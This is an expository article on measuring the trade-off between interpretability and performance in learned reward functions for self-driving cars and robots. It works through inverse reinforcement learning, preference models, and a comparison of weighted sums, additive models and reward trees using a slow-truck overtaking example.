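# Measuring the trade-off between interpretability and performance in learned reward and cost functions for robots and self-driving cars

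## Reward and cost functions in robots and cars

A reward function assigns a number to a state a robot could enter, an action it could take, or a whole trajectory, which is the sequence of positions, headings and speeds it would pass through over the next few seconds. Higher numbers are better. A cost function reverses the sign, and people who build cars tend to talk of costs where people in machine learning talk of rewards. Robots and self-driving cars choose between possible motions by comparing these numbers. Engineers have usually written the functions by hand, but an algorithm can also learn one from human driving or from human judgements about driving. The learned function may be a short formula that a person can check term by term, or a neural network with so many interacting parameters that nobody can follow the calculation. The network can express more, so it might drive or fly better.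 One can try to measure any improvement, but this requires knowing where the reward function is used in the system and what it does there.

### From candidates to a chosen motion

The planner uses an estimate of the surroundings from the sensors to search for the motion with the highest reward. It passes its choice to a low-level controller, which works out the steering, throttle or rotor commands. Only the planner uses this reward, and it runs more slowly than the controller. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a drone whose planner produces trajectories about ten times a second while its flight controller corrects the motion about two hundred times a second.

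A simple way to build a planner is to generate candidate motions, discard the unsafe ones, score the rest and execute the best. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this design for DriveIRL, a planner that drove a car in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. Its generator combines acceleration profiles, from hard braking to moderate acceleration, with paths that bring the car back to its route, and usually produces 50 to 150 candidates. A safety filter then discards any trajectory that fails a braking test. The car must be able to follow the trajectory for one second and then brake firmly, while the vehicles around it brake hard, and still stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead. A neural network scores the remaining candidates, the controller tracks the best-scoring one, and the cycle repeats with new observations.

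The scorer works on features, which are measured quantities that the reward takes as input, rather than on raw camera images. DriveIRL has six groups of features, including the time to a predicted collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and the maximum jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt.

The filter may make two rewards look more alike than they would without it, because it blocks some of the worst choices a reward could lead to. In the replayed test scenes of Phan-Minh and colleagues, it cut the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 but slightly lowered the comfort score.

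*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes the more general form of planning, in which an optimiser searches for the sequence of control inputs with the lowest total cost over the plan's time steps, rather than choosing from a list. The sequence must obey the vehicle's dynamics, stay within limits on state and control, and avoid collisions. The collision constraint serves the same purpose as the filter. In reinforcement learning, the search happens earlier, during training. An algorithm trains a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, to collect as much reward as it can, and the robot follows that policy at run time. An engineer can therefore learn from a readable reward what the policy was trained to achieve, but not exactly what it will do.

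### A car behind a slow truck

Suppose a car has caught up with a slow truck and the lane to its left is free. All the numbers here are invented. Three candidates for the next ten seconds have passed the safety filter, and the reward uses three features: the gap (the shortest distance to a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane, in metres), the maximum jerk (in metres per second cubed) and the progress (the distance covered, in metres). It combines them in a weighted sum:

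reward = 0.1 × gap − 0.5 × jerk + 0.05 × progress

| Candidate | Gap | Jerk | Progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 30 | 0.5 | 150 | 3.0 − 0.25 + 7.5 = 10.25 |
| Overtake gently | 20 | 1.5 | 190 | 2.0 − 0.75 + 9.5 = 10.75 |
| Overtake hard | 10 | 4.0 | 210 | 1.0 − 2.0 + 10.5 = 9.50 |

The form of a structured reward lets a person follow the calculation from named features to the final number. Its weights can be read as exchange rates between features. For a car that overtakes gently, for example, a metre of gap is worth two metres of progress, and one extra unit of jerk cancels out ten metres of progress.

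One can also find a fault in the formula without running the car. The formula gives the last metre of gap no more weight than the thirtieth. A fourth candidate that covered 240 metres with the same jerk as the gentle overtake, but came within one metre of the truck, would score 0.1 − 0.75 + 12.0 = 11.35 and win unless a filter rejected it.

A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each could take the same three features as input. It would have 10,601 parameters instead of three weights. It could learn that an extra metre of gap matters far more at two metres than at thirty, or that a sharp jerk is acceptable when it opens a gap that has become too short. This is a deep reward, one that a neural network computes with too many interacting parameters for a person to follow. An engineer can still evaluate it at any point, including the fourth candidate, but has to know which points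 to try, because the rate of exchange between gap and progress may now differ from one situation to the next and can't be read from any single parameter.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

The weights are hard to choose by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. Demonstrating a behaviour is easier, so inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

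Human drivers are inconsistent, so the explanation had better allow for some noise. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied what became the standard way of doing so. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. Their method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those averages. When the outcomes of actions are certain, that distribution has a simple form:

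P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Σ exp(r(τ′))

Here, τ is a trajectory, P(τ) is the probability that the demonstrator takes it, and r(τ) is its reward. The exponential function, exp, turns any reward into a positive number and makes a slightly better trajectory noticeably more likely. The sum Σ runs over all available trajectories τ′ and makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the truck example, the three exponentials are about 28,280 for staying behind, 46,630 for the gentle overtake and 13,360 for the hard one. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.32, 0.53 and 0.15. Under this model, a driver with these preferences stays behind the truck about a third of the time, so observing one such driver stay behind would not refute the model.

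Learning means adjusting the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each weight rises if the demonstrated value of its feature is above the current model's expected value, and falls if it is below. Suppose the human driver overtook gently, making 190 metres of progress with a gap of 20 metres. Averaged over the model's three probabilities, the expected progress is 180.2 metres and the expected gap is 21.7 metres, so the weight on progress should rise and the weight on the gap should fall. With a large set of demonstrations, the algorithm compares the average demonstrated value of each feature with the average expected value, and stops when they match.

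The sum in the denominator causes most of the practical difficulty, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for computing it, and in their experiments they also restricted the sum to a class of reasonably good paths. Phan-Minh and colleagues sum over DriveIRL's candidate paths, which don't include the human's actual path. They found it better to treat the nearest candidate as the demonstration, which gave a comfort score of 0.840, compared with 0.553 when they trained on the raw human path.

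A reward that explains the demonstrations need not be the one the demonstrator had in mind. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and adding a constant to all three scores in the truck example would leave the probabilities unchanged. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that even rewards that differ by more than a constant can predict the same behaviour in the environment where the data came from, but different behaviour once the dynamics of that environment change. Being able to read a reward's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that they describe what drivers want.

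### Learning a reward from preferences

Sometimes nobody can demonstrate the task well, though most people could say which of two attempts was better. Preference learning uses such judgements. A person looks at two trajectories and picks one, and the algorithm looks for a reward that agrees with the picks. The usual link between the two is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

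P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(r(τ₁)) / (exp(r(τ₁)) + exp(r(τ₂)))

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two trajectories being compared. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that the judge picks τ₁. As before, r gives the reward of a trajectory and exp is the exponential function. Training adjusts r to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible.

The formula is the maximum-entropy formula applied to two candidates, and the probability depends on the difference between their rewards. The gentle overtake has a reward 0.5 higher than staying behind, which gives a probability of 0.62 that a judge prefers it. Its reward is 1.25 higher than the hard overtake's, which gives 0.78. Rawat and Rust derive a relation of the same form for choices between actions, where the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in value. Economists were using it to estimate preferences well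 before roboticists did. The model assumes that a judge errs more often the closer the two rewards are, and in the same way whatever the trajectories look like. Real judges may not fit this assumption. For example, if a judge never notices jerk on a video, the reward learned from their judgements will not account for it.

Neither formula depends on how r is computed, so r can be a weighted sum or a neural network. This makes comparison easier, because one can keep the data and the learning rule fixed and change only the form of the reward.

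### From weighted sums to networks

The early work all used weighted sums of features. Abbeel and Ng built a highway simulator with 15 features, covering the lane the car was in and the distance to the nearest car in that lane, and one of them drove in it for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm imitated every style, and the weights mostly made sense. The weight on collisions was −0.0767 after the "nice" demonstration and +0.2340 after the "nasty" one, in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. An engineer who saw a positive weight on collisions would know something was wrong before any car moved. Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees only that the resulting behaviour scores about as well as the expert's on the expert's unknown reward, and guarantees nothing about the weights.

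They also showed that when a weighted sum of features only approximates the true reward, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in the approximation. With a separate feature for every combination of state and action, a weighted sum can represent any reward, so the limitation lies as much in the choice of features as in the weighted sum. Outperforming a weighted sum of poor hand-picked features therefore does not show that a deep reward outperforms structured rewards in general.

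Studies using real vehicles and real driving data appeared in 2008. *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) inferred the trade-offs between several costs from a few demonstrations and applied them to a robotic car in a parking lot. Ziebart and colleagues learned the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of driving. Their reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and they could express the learned preferences in seconds of travel time. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of the distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route.

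Researchers then looked for alternatives to the weighted sum. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) describes a progression from Gaussian processes and boosting, two older techniques for fitting curved functions, to neural networks. *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) notes that the maximum-entropy method already produces an error signal for the reward of each state, which is how often the demonstrator visited the state minus how often the model predicts a visit. Back-propagation, the standard procedure for training networks, can use that signal to adjust the network's parameters. The weighted sum is the special case of a network with a single linear output and no hidden layers. On a simulated task whose true reward depended on combinations of features, the deep version did better than the linear one.

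The models have since grown. DriveIRL's scorer has readable features and about 88,700 parameters. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps learned a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and that the function improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

If that function misjudges a street, a traveller loses a few minutes. The same mistake in a car's trajectory scorer can put someone in hospital, and it is more likely to matter there because the planner always picks the highest-scoring candidate, even when that score is high by mistake. An engineer can look for such mistakes in a weighted sum in advance, as with the fourth candidate behind the truck, but has to rely on tests for a deep reward, and the data for building those tests contains few dangerous situations. Hu and colleagues judge that the opacity of learned planners makes formal safety verification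 and debugging extremely difficult. They report that developers therefore often confine learning to higher-level decisions, such as choosing a manoeuvre, and keep conventional methods underneath as a safeguard. Such a safeguard covers the hazards its designers wrote into it. DriveIRL's filter, for example, checks the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the score determines how the car behaves within that limit.

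## What the trade-off is and whether it can be measured

To speak of a trade-off between interpretability and performance is to claim that a robot drives or flies worse because somebody insisted on a reward that people can read. The claim becomes a quantity when one builds the same system twice, once with a deep reward and once with a structured reward, and compares the results:

G = J(deep) − J(structured)

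J is a measure of performance, such as the distance a car covers per collision, and J(deep) and J(structured) are its values for the two versions of the system. G is the performance gap. A positive G is the performance lost by using a readable reward, and a negative G means that the system with the readable reward performed better.

J has to measure behaviour independently of both rewards. If J were the deep reward, the deep version would almost automatically score higher, since its planner is built to maximise J. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) separates the learned reward, R, from the true fitness of a behaviour, F. A policy's fitness depends on how much reward it collects under R and on how well R agrees with F.

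### What has to stay fixed

G has a value only once the features, the training data, the planner and J are fixed. In the example of the car behind the slow truck, the weighted sum scored a fourth candidate highest, which covered 240 metres but came within one metre of the truck. Suppose a deep reward scores the gentle overtake highest, which covers 190 metres, and let J be the progress in metres, minus 500 if the gap falls below two metres. Without a safety filter, J is 190 for the deep reward and 240 − 500 = −260 for the weighted sum, so G is 450. A filter that rejects the fourth candidate reduces G to zero, because both planners then choose the gentle overtake. Adding the term −10/gap to the weighted sum also reduces G to zero, without any filter, because it takes 10 points off the fourth candidate and only half a point off the gentle overtake, which then scores highest.

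The comparison can also use more than one structured reward. Trees with three, twenty and two hundred leaves may each reach a different J, so a series of models gives a curve, and G depends on the point one picks. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, traced such curves for 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. On all 52, the training error of the best model fell at first, then stayed roughly level while the set of models kept growing. A tree from the steep part of the curve will look much worse than a network on the same data, though a larger tree from the level part may be hardly worse.

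One widely discussed graph of the trade-off comes from the American defence research agency DARPA. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the graph isn't based on data and its axes have no units. She adds that anyone can produce a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it performs worse. Interpretability is harder to measure than performance. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and compared them mainly on performance, because they saw no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model. Decision trees can be ranked by their number of leaves, but that doesn't establish whether a tree with 20 leaves is easier to read than a weighted sum of 20 features.

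### Why the larger model can do worse

One argument would settle the sign of G in advance. A large enough network can reproduce any weighted sum, so the deep version should never do worse. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give the general form of this argument. They leave open what interpretability is and model only the act of demanding it. Out of a set of models H, people accept a subset H_I as readable, and the algorithm has to choose from the subset. It follows that

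min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

where R(h) is the probability that model h gets a new case wrong. The best model in the whole set is at least as good as the best one in a part of it, and the same holds for the error on the training data. But the inequality compares only the best models available. It doesn't show that the algorithm finds them, or that the model with the best fit produces the best behaviour.

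The algorithm chooses a model using a limited sample, and a larger set contains more models that fit the sample by luck. Dziugaite and colleagues bound the resulting error by roughly √(C/m), where m is the number of training cases and C is the capacity of the set, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. With 10,000 cases and ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.03 for a set of capacity 10 and 0.1 for a set of capacity 100. If the best model in the larger set is only slightly better than the best readable model, the added error can outweigh that advantage, and the readable model then predicts better. With ten million cases, both bounds are below 0.004, so restricting the set to readable models has little benefit. If the larger set contains a nearly perfect model, however, its error may shrink like C/m, which gives 0.01 for 10,000 cases, less than the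 smaller set's 0.03. All of these figures are upper limits, so the actual errors may fall in a different order.

This theory covers binary classification, which includes predicting which of two trajectories a judge will pick, provided the pairs are drawn independently. It therefore applies to how well a reward fits the judgements, but not to how a planner behaves when it uses that reward.

Training can also fail to find the best-fitting model, and requiring a readable form may make this more likely. For example, a rule might reject a trajectory if A or B or C holds, where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all be true. Dziugaite and colleagues recall a proof that, under a standard assumption of computer science, no efficient algorithm can learn every rule of this kind if it must write the rule in that same form. An algorithm can efficiently learn an equivalent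 rule, with the same accuracy as the short one, if it may write it as one long list of three-way alternatives. But with 20 yes-or-no inputs there are up to 64,000 such alternatives to choose from, and few people would call the result readable.

This problem also affects reward trees, but less severely. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for a simulated aircraft from comparisons between flights. A tree's splits can't be adjusted gradually in the way a network is trained, so the researchers added one split at a time, choosing whichever looked best at each step. Changing the criterion for choosing splits consistently improved the trees, although the form of the reward stayed the same. Part of the performance gap between the earlier trees and the networks was therefore due to the search for a tree. A more thorough search takes longer. Billa and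 colleagues found that methods that optimise directly for sparse models need significantly more training time, which they call an "interpretability tax".

The aircraft experiments also show that a learned reward can fit preferences better and still lead to worse behaviour. An oracle, a known reward that stood in for the human judge, supplied the comparisons and scored the flights. On two of the three tasks, Bewley and colleagues found that trees predicted the direction of the oracle's preferences more accurately than networks did, yet the aircraft scored better with the networks. In some runs, an aircraft with a learned reward outscored one that planned with the oracle itself, perhaps because the learned reward was easier for the planner to follow. So even if the larger model fits the training objective better, it will not necessarily achieve a higher J.

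### Splitting the gap

Dziugaite and colleagues split a model's error into parts due to limited models, limited data and imperfect training, and one can split G in a similar way. For each form of reward, the planner would run with three versions: the one that would fit best with unlimited data, the one that fits the available data best, and the one that training returns. The values of J in this table are invented.

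| Reward given to the planner | J, structured | J, deep | Deep minus structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit with unlimited data | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Best fit to the available data | 78 | 83 | 5 |
| Reward that training returns | 75 | 82 | 7 |

G is 7, the difference in the last row. The approximation part is 10, the advantage the deep form would have with unlimited data and perfect training. Limited data lowered the structured reward's score by 2 points and the deep reward's by 7, so the estimation part is −5. Imperfect training lowered the structured reward's score by 3 points and the deep reward's by 1, so the optimisation part is +2. The three parts add up to 10 − 5 + 2 = 7.

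Each part of G has a different remedy. Enough data to eliminate the estimation part would raise G to 12, while a perfect search for the structured reward would cut it to 4. Only the approximation part reflects the form of the reward itself. The nested-model argument shows that this part can't be negative when measured by fit to the training objective, but it can be negative when measured in J. In a real project, only the last row can be observed, but training both rewards on growing amounts of data shows which way the estimation part is moving.

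### Learned parameters and unreadable form

A team that replaces a hand-set weighted sum with a learned network both learns the parameters from data and gives up a form that people can read. If the car then drives better, a learned weighted sum might have produced most of the improvement. G measures only the effect of changing the form, so the right comparison for the network is a structured reward learned from the same data. A factorial design, which varies the two changes separately, can separate their effects.

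In an example from medicine, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, predicted whether a donated kidney would be accepted within its first 100 offers. On 21,574 test kidneys, XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, was right in 81.5 per cent of cases, and a single decision tree was right in 78.8 per cent. An existing clinical index, adjusted to the task only by a calibration curve, was 7.6 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost. Comparing only the index with XGBoost would suggest that readability lowers accuracy by 7.6 points, but the single tree, which is also readable, was only 2.7 points behind.

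The 4.9-point part of that difference combines the effects of learning and better information, because the tree and XGBoost had the full set of donor measurements, whereas the index is a single number. The remaining 2.7 points may partly reflect how well the tree was optimised, since it came from CART, an algorithm published in 1984. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare CART with a deep model from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

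### Whether readability usually has a price

Many researchers assume that making a model interpretable makes it perform worse. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia, wrote that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility", a line that Dziugaite and colleagues quote as typical. They note that people in healthcare have rejected black boxes that outperformed interpretable models. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) describes the same trade-off in reward learning, between accurate, expressive rewards and interpretable ones, but reports that policies trained on tree rewards often perform about as well as those trained on neural network rewards. Bewley and colleagues found that the loss in performance varied from task to task, and they expect it to be acceptable in some practical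 applications.

Measurements outside control tend to show a modest loss in performance from using interpretable models. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, summarise a comparison by Ulf Johansson and colleagues on 16 tasks from drug research. The best black box beat the best transparent model by less than 5 per cent in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC on average. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A loss close to 0.1 would be nearly a fifth of that range, which is not obviously small.

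*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) gives a more recent figure. On the classification tasks among its 13 public datasets, four kinds of black-box model averaged an AUC of 0.917. A linear model reached 0.883, and a spline additive model, which learns one curve for each feature and adds up the results, reached 0.900. Giving each feature its own curve closed half the difference between the linear model and the black boxes. In a driving reward, such a curve could make an extra metre of gap to the car ahead matter more at two metres than at thirty. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining difference to interactions between features. An additive reward could not, for instance, tolerate a sharp jerk only when the gap is too short. The paper's intervals of about ±0.004 cover the variation between random splits of the data, but the variation between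 datasets was substantially larger.

Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off. She argues that when data are properly prepared and structured, with features that mean something to people, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved performance much more than changing the algorithm did. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse. She allows that some applications might need a black box, though she had not come across one that did.

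A trajectory scorer that works on gap, jerk and progress seems to meet her condition, but a reward that takes camera images does not. Her grid example also points to a weakness in G. If an engineer reads the structured reward, notices a missing feature and adds it, the readable form has improved the system, but a comparison with fixed features would not count that improvement.

Semenova and colleagues suggest why good readable models might be common. They call the set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's the Rashomon set. If this set is large, it probably contains some simple models. For example, suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 candidate models are in the set, and the simple models are a random draw from the candidates. A draw of 526 models then has a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one from the set. If only 0.1 per cent are in the set, a similar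 chance requires about 5,000 models. Semenova and colleagues admit that random drawing is artificial, since nobody picks simple models that way, and that the guarantee depends on the models' true errors, which nobody can check. They suggest looking at whether many different algorithms do about equally well on the same data, which would be an indirect sign of a large set.

Two rewards from the same Rashomon set do about equally well on the data, but they may lead a car to drive quite differently once the planner reaches situations that the demonstrations never covered. Rawat and Rust found something similar for rewards under changed dynamics.

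The dispute also persists because the two camps have no common measure of readability, a problem that Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) mention in *Improving Explanations*. Garouani and colleagues describe a study by Andrew Bell and colleagues in which people had to predict the output of public policy models and identify the important features. The study found no direct trade-off, but it also found that the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

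### Why prediction results do not carry over to planners

By picking the highest-scoring candidate, a planner in effect searches for inputs that its reward overrates. An ordinary prediction task involves no such search, because the model has no influence on which cases it judges. Suppose a reward badly overrates one trajectory in a thousand. These errors would lower its accuracy in a prediction test on random trajectories by a tenth of a percentage point. A planner that scores 100 such trajectories in each cycle would meet an overrated one about every ten cycles, or once a second if it plans ten times a second, and would execute it whenever the error gave it the highest score.

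AUC hides this problem especially well because it gives equal weight to every pair of a positive and a negative case, while the planner depends on the top of the ranking. Each motion also changes the situation the planner faces next, so an early mistake can lead the car into conditions where no one has tested the reward.

These errors could widen the gap or reverse it. A network can go wrong in more ways where data are sparse, but the weighted sum in the truck example also scored a near-collision too highly. We therefore can't infer even the sign of G for a robot from a loss of 0.017 in AUC or 2.7 points in accuracy.

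### When nobody knows the true utility

A more basic objection to measuring G is that we can't know how much readability reduces performance, judged by what people really want. Bewley and colleagues could compute most of their results only because they used an oracle in place of a human judge. They note that with real people, most of these metrics would be undefined, since nobody knows the true reward.

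The objection is right about human utility as a whole, but measuring G requires only a stated J and the difference between two systems on it. Researchers can count collisions, or show people a drive from each system and ask which they prefer, without writing down a complete reward. An oracle gives an exact J, but the result is then established only for that oracle. Bewley and colleagues saw the largest gap between trees and networks on the task whose oracle was a simple linear function. They suspect that the gap shrinks as the oracle becomes more complex, but have not yet tested this. Measured outcomes limit the result to whatever was measured. If J counts only collisions and progress, two cars can score the same even if one frightens its passengers.

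## The range of reward models from weighted sums to deep networks

Reward models range from a weighted sum with three weights to a network that takes camera images, with several forms in between, and the performance gap depends on which two one compares. The table gives the scores that eight example models assign to the candidates in the slow-truck example. "Close pass" is the fourth candidate, which comes within one metre of the truck. All the parameters are invented.

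| Reward model | Stay behind | Gentle overtake | Hard overtake | Close pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10.25 | 10.75 | 9.50 | 11.35 |
| Additive model | 9.92 | 10.25 | 8.50 | 1.35 |
| Reward tree | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Differentiable tree, soft output | 2.12 | 2.66 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| Short program | 10.25 | 10.75 | 9.50 | −100 |
| Weighted sum with weights for rain | 16.25 | 14.75 | 11.50 | 11.55 |
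| Small network on the three features | 10.25 | 10.75 | 9.50 | 1.95 |
| Network on camera images | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.54 | −0.91 |

Each model has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row. The rows are ordered roughly from least to most flexible, based on what a typical-sized model of each kind can express. The order isn't strict, because a tree with enough leaves or a long enough program can approximate almost any reward.

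### Weighted sums

The general form of a weighted sum is

r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features and w₁ to wₙ their weights. The rate of exchange between two features is the same everywhere, and more of a feature is either always better or always worse. If the feature is speed, a weighted sum therefore can't give 50 km/h a higher reward than both 30 and 70 km/h. An engineer can solve this by using the distance from a target speed as the feature instead, so much of what a weighted sum can express depends on its features.

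Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, automated the choice of reward features for four simulated walking and running robots. Their candidates were the robot's state variables and the products of two or three of them. They first estimated the probability of each expert trajectory by smoothing the recorded states into a probability distribution. In the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of that probability rises with the reward, so a feature that correlates with it probably belongs in the reward. They kept the most strongly correlated features and learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The resulting rewards have 10 to 20 parameters, while the networks used for comparison have 609.

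The selection step has two weaknesses. A trajectory may be common because the robot's physics makes it likely, rather than because the expert valued it. The test also evaluates features one at a time, so it can discard a feature that matters only in combination with another. The final formula is short, but a product of three joint velocities is hard to picture.

### Additive models

An additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

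r(x) = f₁(gap) + f₂(jerk) + f₃(progress)

The version in the table adds the term −10/gap, used earlier to reject the close pass, to the weighted sum. The terms for jerk and progress stay linear, and f₁(gap) = 0.1 × gap − 10/gap. A person can read the whole model from three plots. Increasing the gap from two metres to three adds 1.77 points, as much as 35 metres of progress, while increasing it from 30 metres to 31 adds 0.11 points, as much as about two metres of progress.

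Building each curve from fixed bumps or steps along the feature's range turns the model back into a weighted sum with more features. The curves can then be learned from demonstrations or preferences with the same methods as before.

Such a model still cannot represent interactions between features. In the example, a jerk of 4 is penalised 1.75 points more than a jerk of 0.5 whether the gap is 30 metres or 3 metres. Adding a surface for a pair of features, such as gap and jerk, allows them to interact, and the surface can be drawn as a heat map. Three features need at most three heat maps, but 20 features could need 190, which is too many for anyone to study.

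### Reward trees

A reward tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. The tests lead to a leaf, and the leaf holds a fixed reward. The tree in the table has four leaves:

- gap below 5.5 metres: reward 0
- gap from 5.5 to 15 metres: reward 1
- gap of 15 metres or more and progress below 170 metres: reward 2
- gap of 15 metres or more and progress of at least 170 metres: reward 3

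*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* explains that a tree is also a kind of weighted sum. Each leaf defines a feature that equals 1 inside the leaf and 0 outside, and the leaf's reward is that feature's weight. A trajectory's total reward is the number of time steps it spends in each leaf times that leaf's reward, summed over all leaves. Learning a tree therefore means finding the features as well as the weights. Searching directly for the best combination would take far too much computation, so Bewley and colleagues build the tree in four stages.

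They begin with return estimation, which ignores the features. The algorithm assigns each recorded trajectory i a number gᵢ, an estimate of its total reward, and adjusts these numbers to maximize the probability of the recorded preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. If the preferences are perfectly consistent, the fit keeps improving as the numbers move further apart. The researchers therefore fix the scale by setting the standard deviation of the estimates to the average trajectory length and either the lowest or the highest estimate to zero.

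The next stage turns these totals into leaf rewards:

r_l = Σᵢ nᵢₗ (gᵢ/Tᵢ) / Σᵢ nᵢₗ

Tᵢ is the number of time steps in trajectory i, and nᵢₗ is how many of them fall in leaf l. Suppose 30 of a leaf's time steps come from a flight averaging 2 points per step, and 10 come from a flight averaging 0.4. The leaf's reward is (30 × 2 + 10 × 0.4)/40 = 1.6. An engineer who doubts the number can trace it back to those two flights. But the formula spreads credit evenly over a flight, so one very bad second lowers the reward of every leaf the aircraft passed through, and only averaging over many flights corrects this.

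The algorithm then grows the tree one split at a time. At each step, it tries every leaf, feature and threshold, and keeps the split that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences, counting a tie as wrong. It stops when no single split reduces that number or the tree reaches its size limit.

The last stage, pruning, removes tests one by one until only the root is left, each time choosing the removal that does least harm. From this series of shrinking trees, the algorithm keeps the one with the lowest value of

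wrong preferences + α × number of leaves

where α sets the price of a leaf. In the aircraft experiments the final trees had about 20 leaves.

The truck example illustrates the stages if each candidate counts as a trajectory with one time step. A judge ranks the gentle overtake first, then staying behind, the hard overtake and the close pass. Without rescaling, let their return estimates be 3, 2, 1 and 0, in that order. A single leaf gives all four candidates the same reward, so all six pairs are ties and count as wrong. A split at a gap of 15 metres puts the two preferred candidates in a leaf worth 2.5 and the other two in a leaf worth 0.5, which leaves two wrong pairs. Two more splits correct those and give the tree in the table. If α is 0.5, pruning keeps the tree with four leaves, which has a total of 2. If α is 1.5, that tree's total is 6, so pruning keeps the tree with two leaves, which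 has a total of 5.

A split at 200 metres of progress would have separated the four candidates just as well as the split at a 15-metre gap, because the two candidates that came closest to the truck also made the most progress. A tree with that split would penalise progress. A person reading the tree could see the mistake and collect comparisons that separate the two features. A network trained on the same four candidates might learn the same mistake, but nobody would find it by looking at the parameters.

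The main limitation of a tree is that its reward is constant within each leaf. A gap of six metres scores the same as one of 14, so the planner gains nothing by widening the gap until it reaches 15 metres. A tree needs many leaves to approximate a steady slope, which a weighted sum represents with one number.

### Differentiable trees

When a tree grows one split at a time, later stages can remove a poor threshold but can't adjust it. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* avoids this by replacing each test with a probability of taking the left branch:

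p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term w·x is a weighted sum of the features, b shifts the threshold, and β controls how sharp the test is. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. The soft output of the tree is the average of all the leaf rewards, weighted by these probabilities:

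r(x) = Σₗ Pₗ(x) rₗ

Pₗ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf l and rₗ is its reward. The predicted reward now changes smoothly with the tests and leaf rewards, so back-propagation can adjust them together to fit the preferences. The user must first specify either a list of possible rewards or a minimum and a maximum, and each leaf learns a mixture of them.

The version in the table softens the tests of the reward tree above, with a sharpness of 0.4 per metre of gap and 0.1 per metre of progress. The gentle overtake has a probability of 0.88 of passing the 15-metre test and the same probability of passing the progress test. The leaf worth 3 therefore gets a probability of 0.776, the leaf worth 2 gets 0.105, the leaf worth 1 gets 0.119 and the leaf worth 0 gets almost nothing. The weighted average is 2.66.

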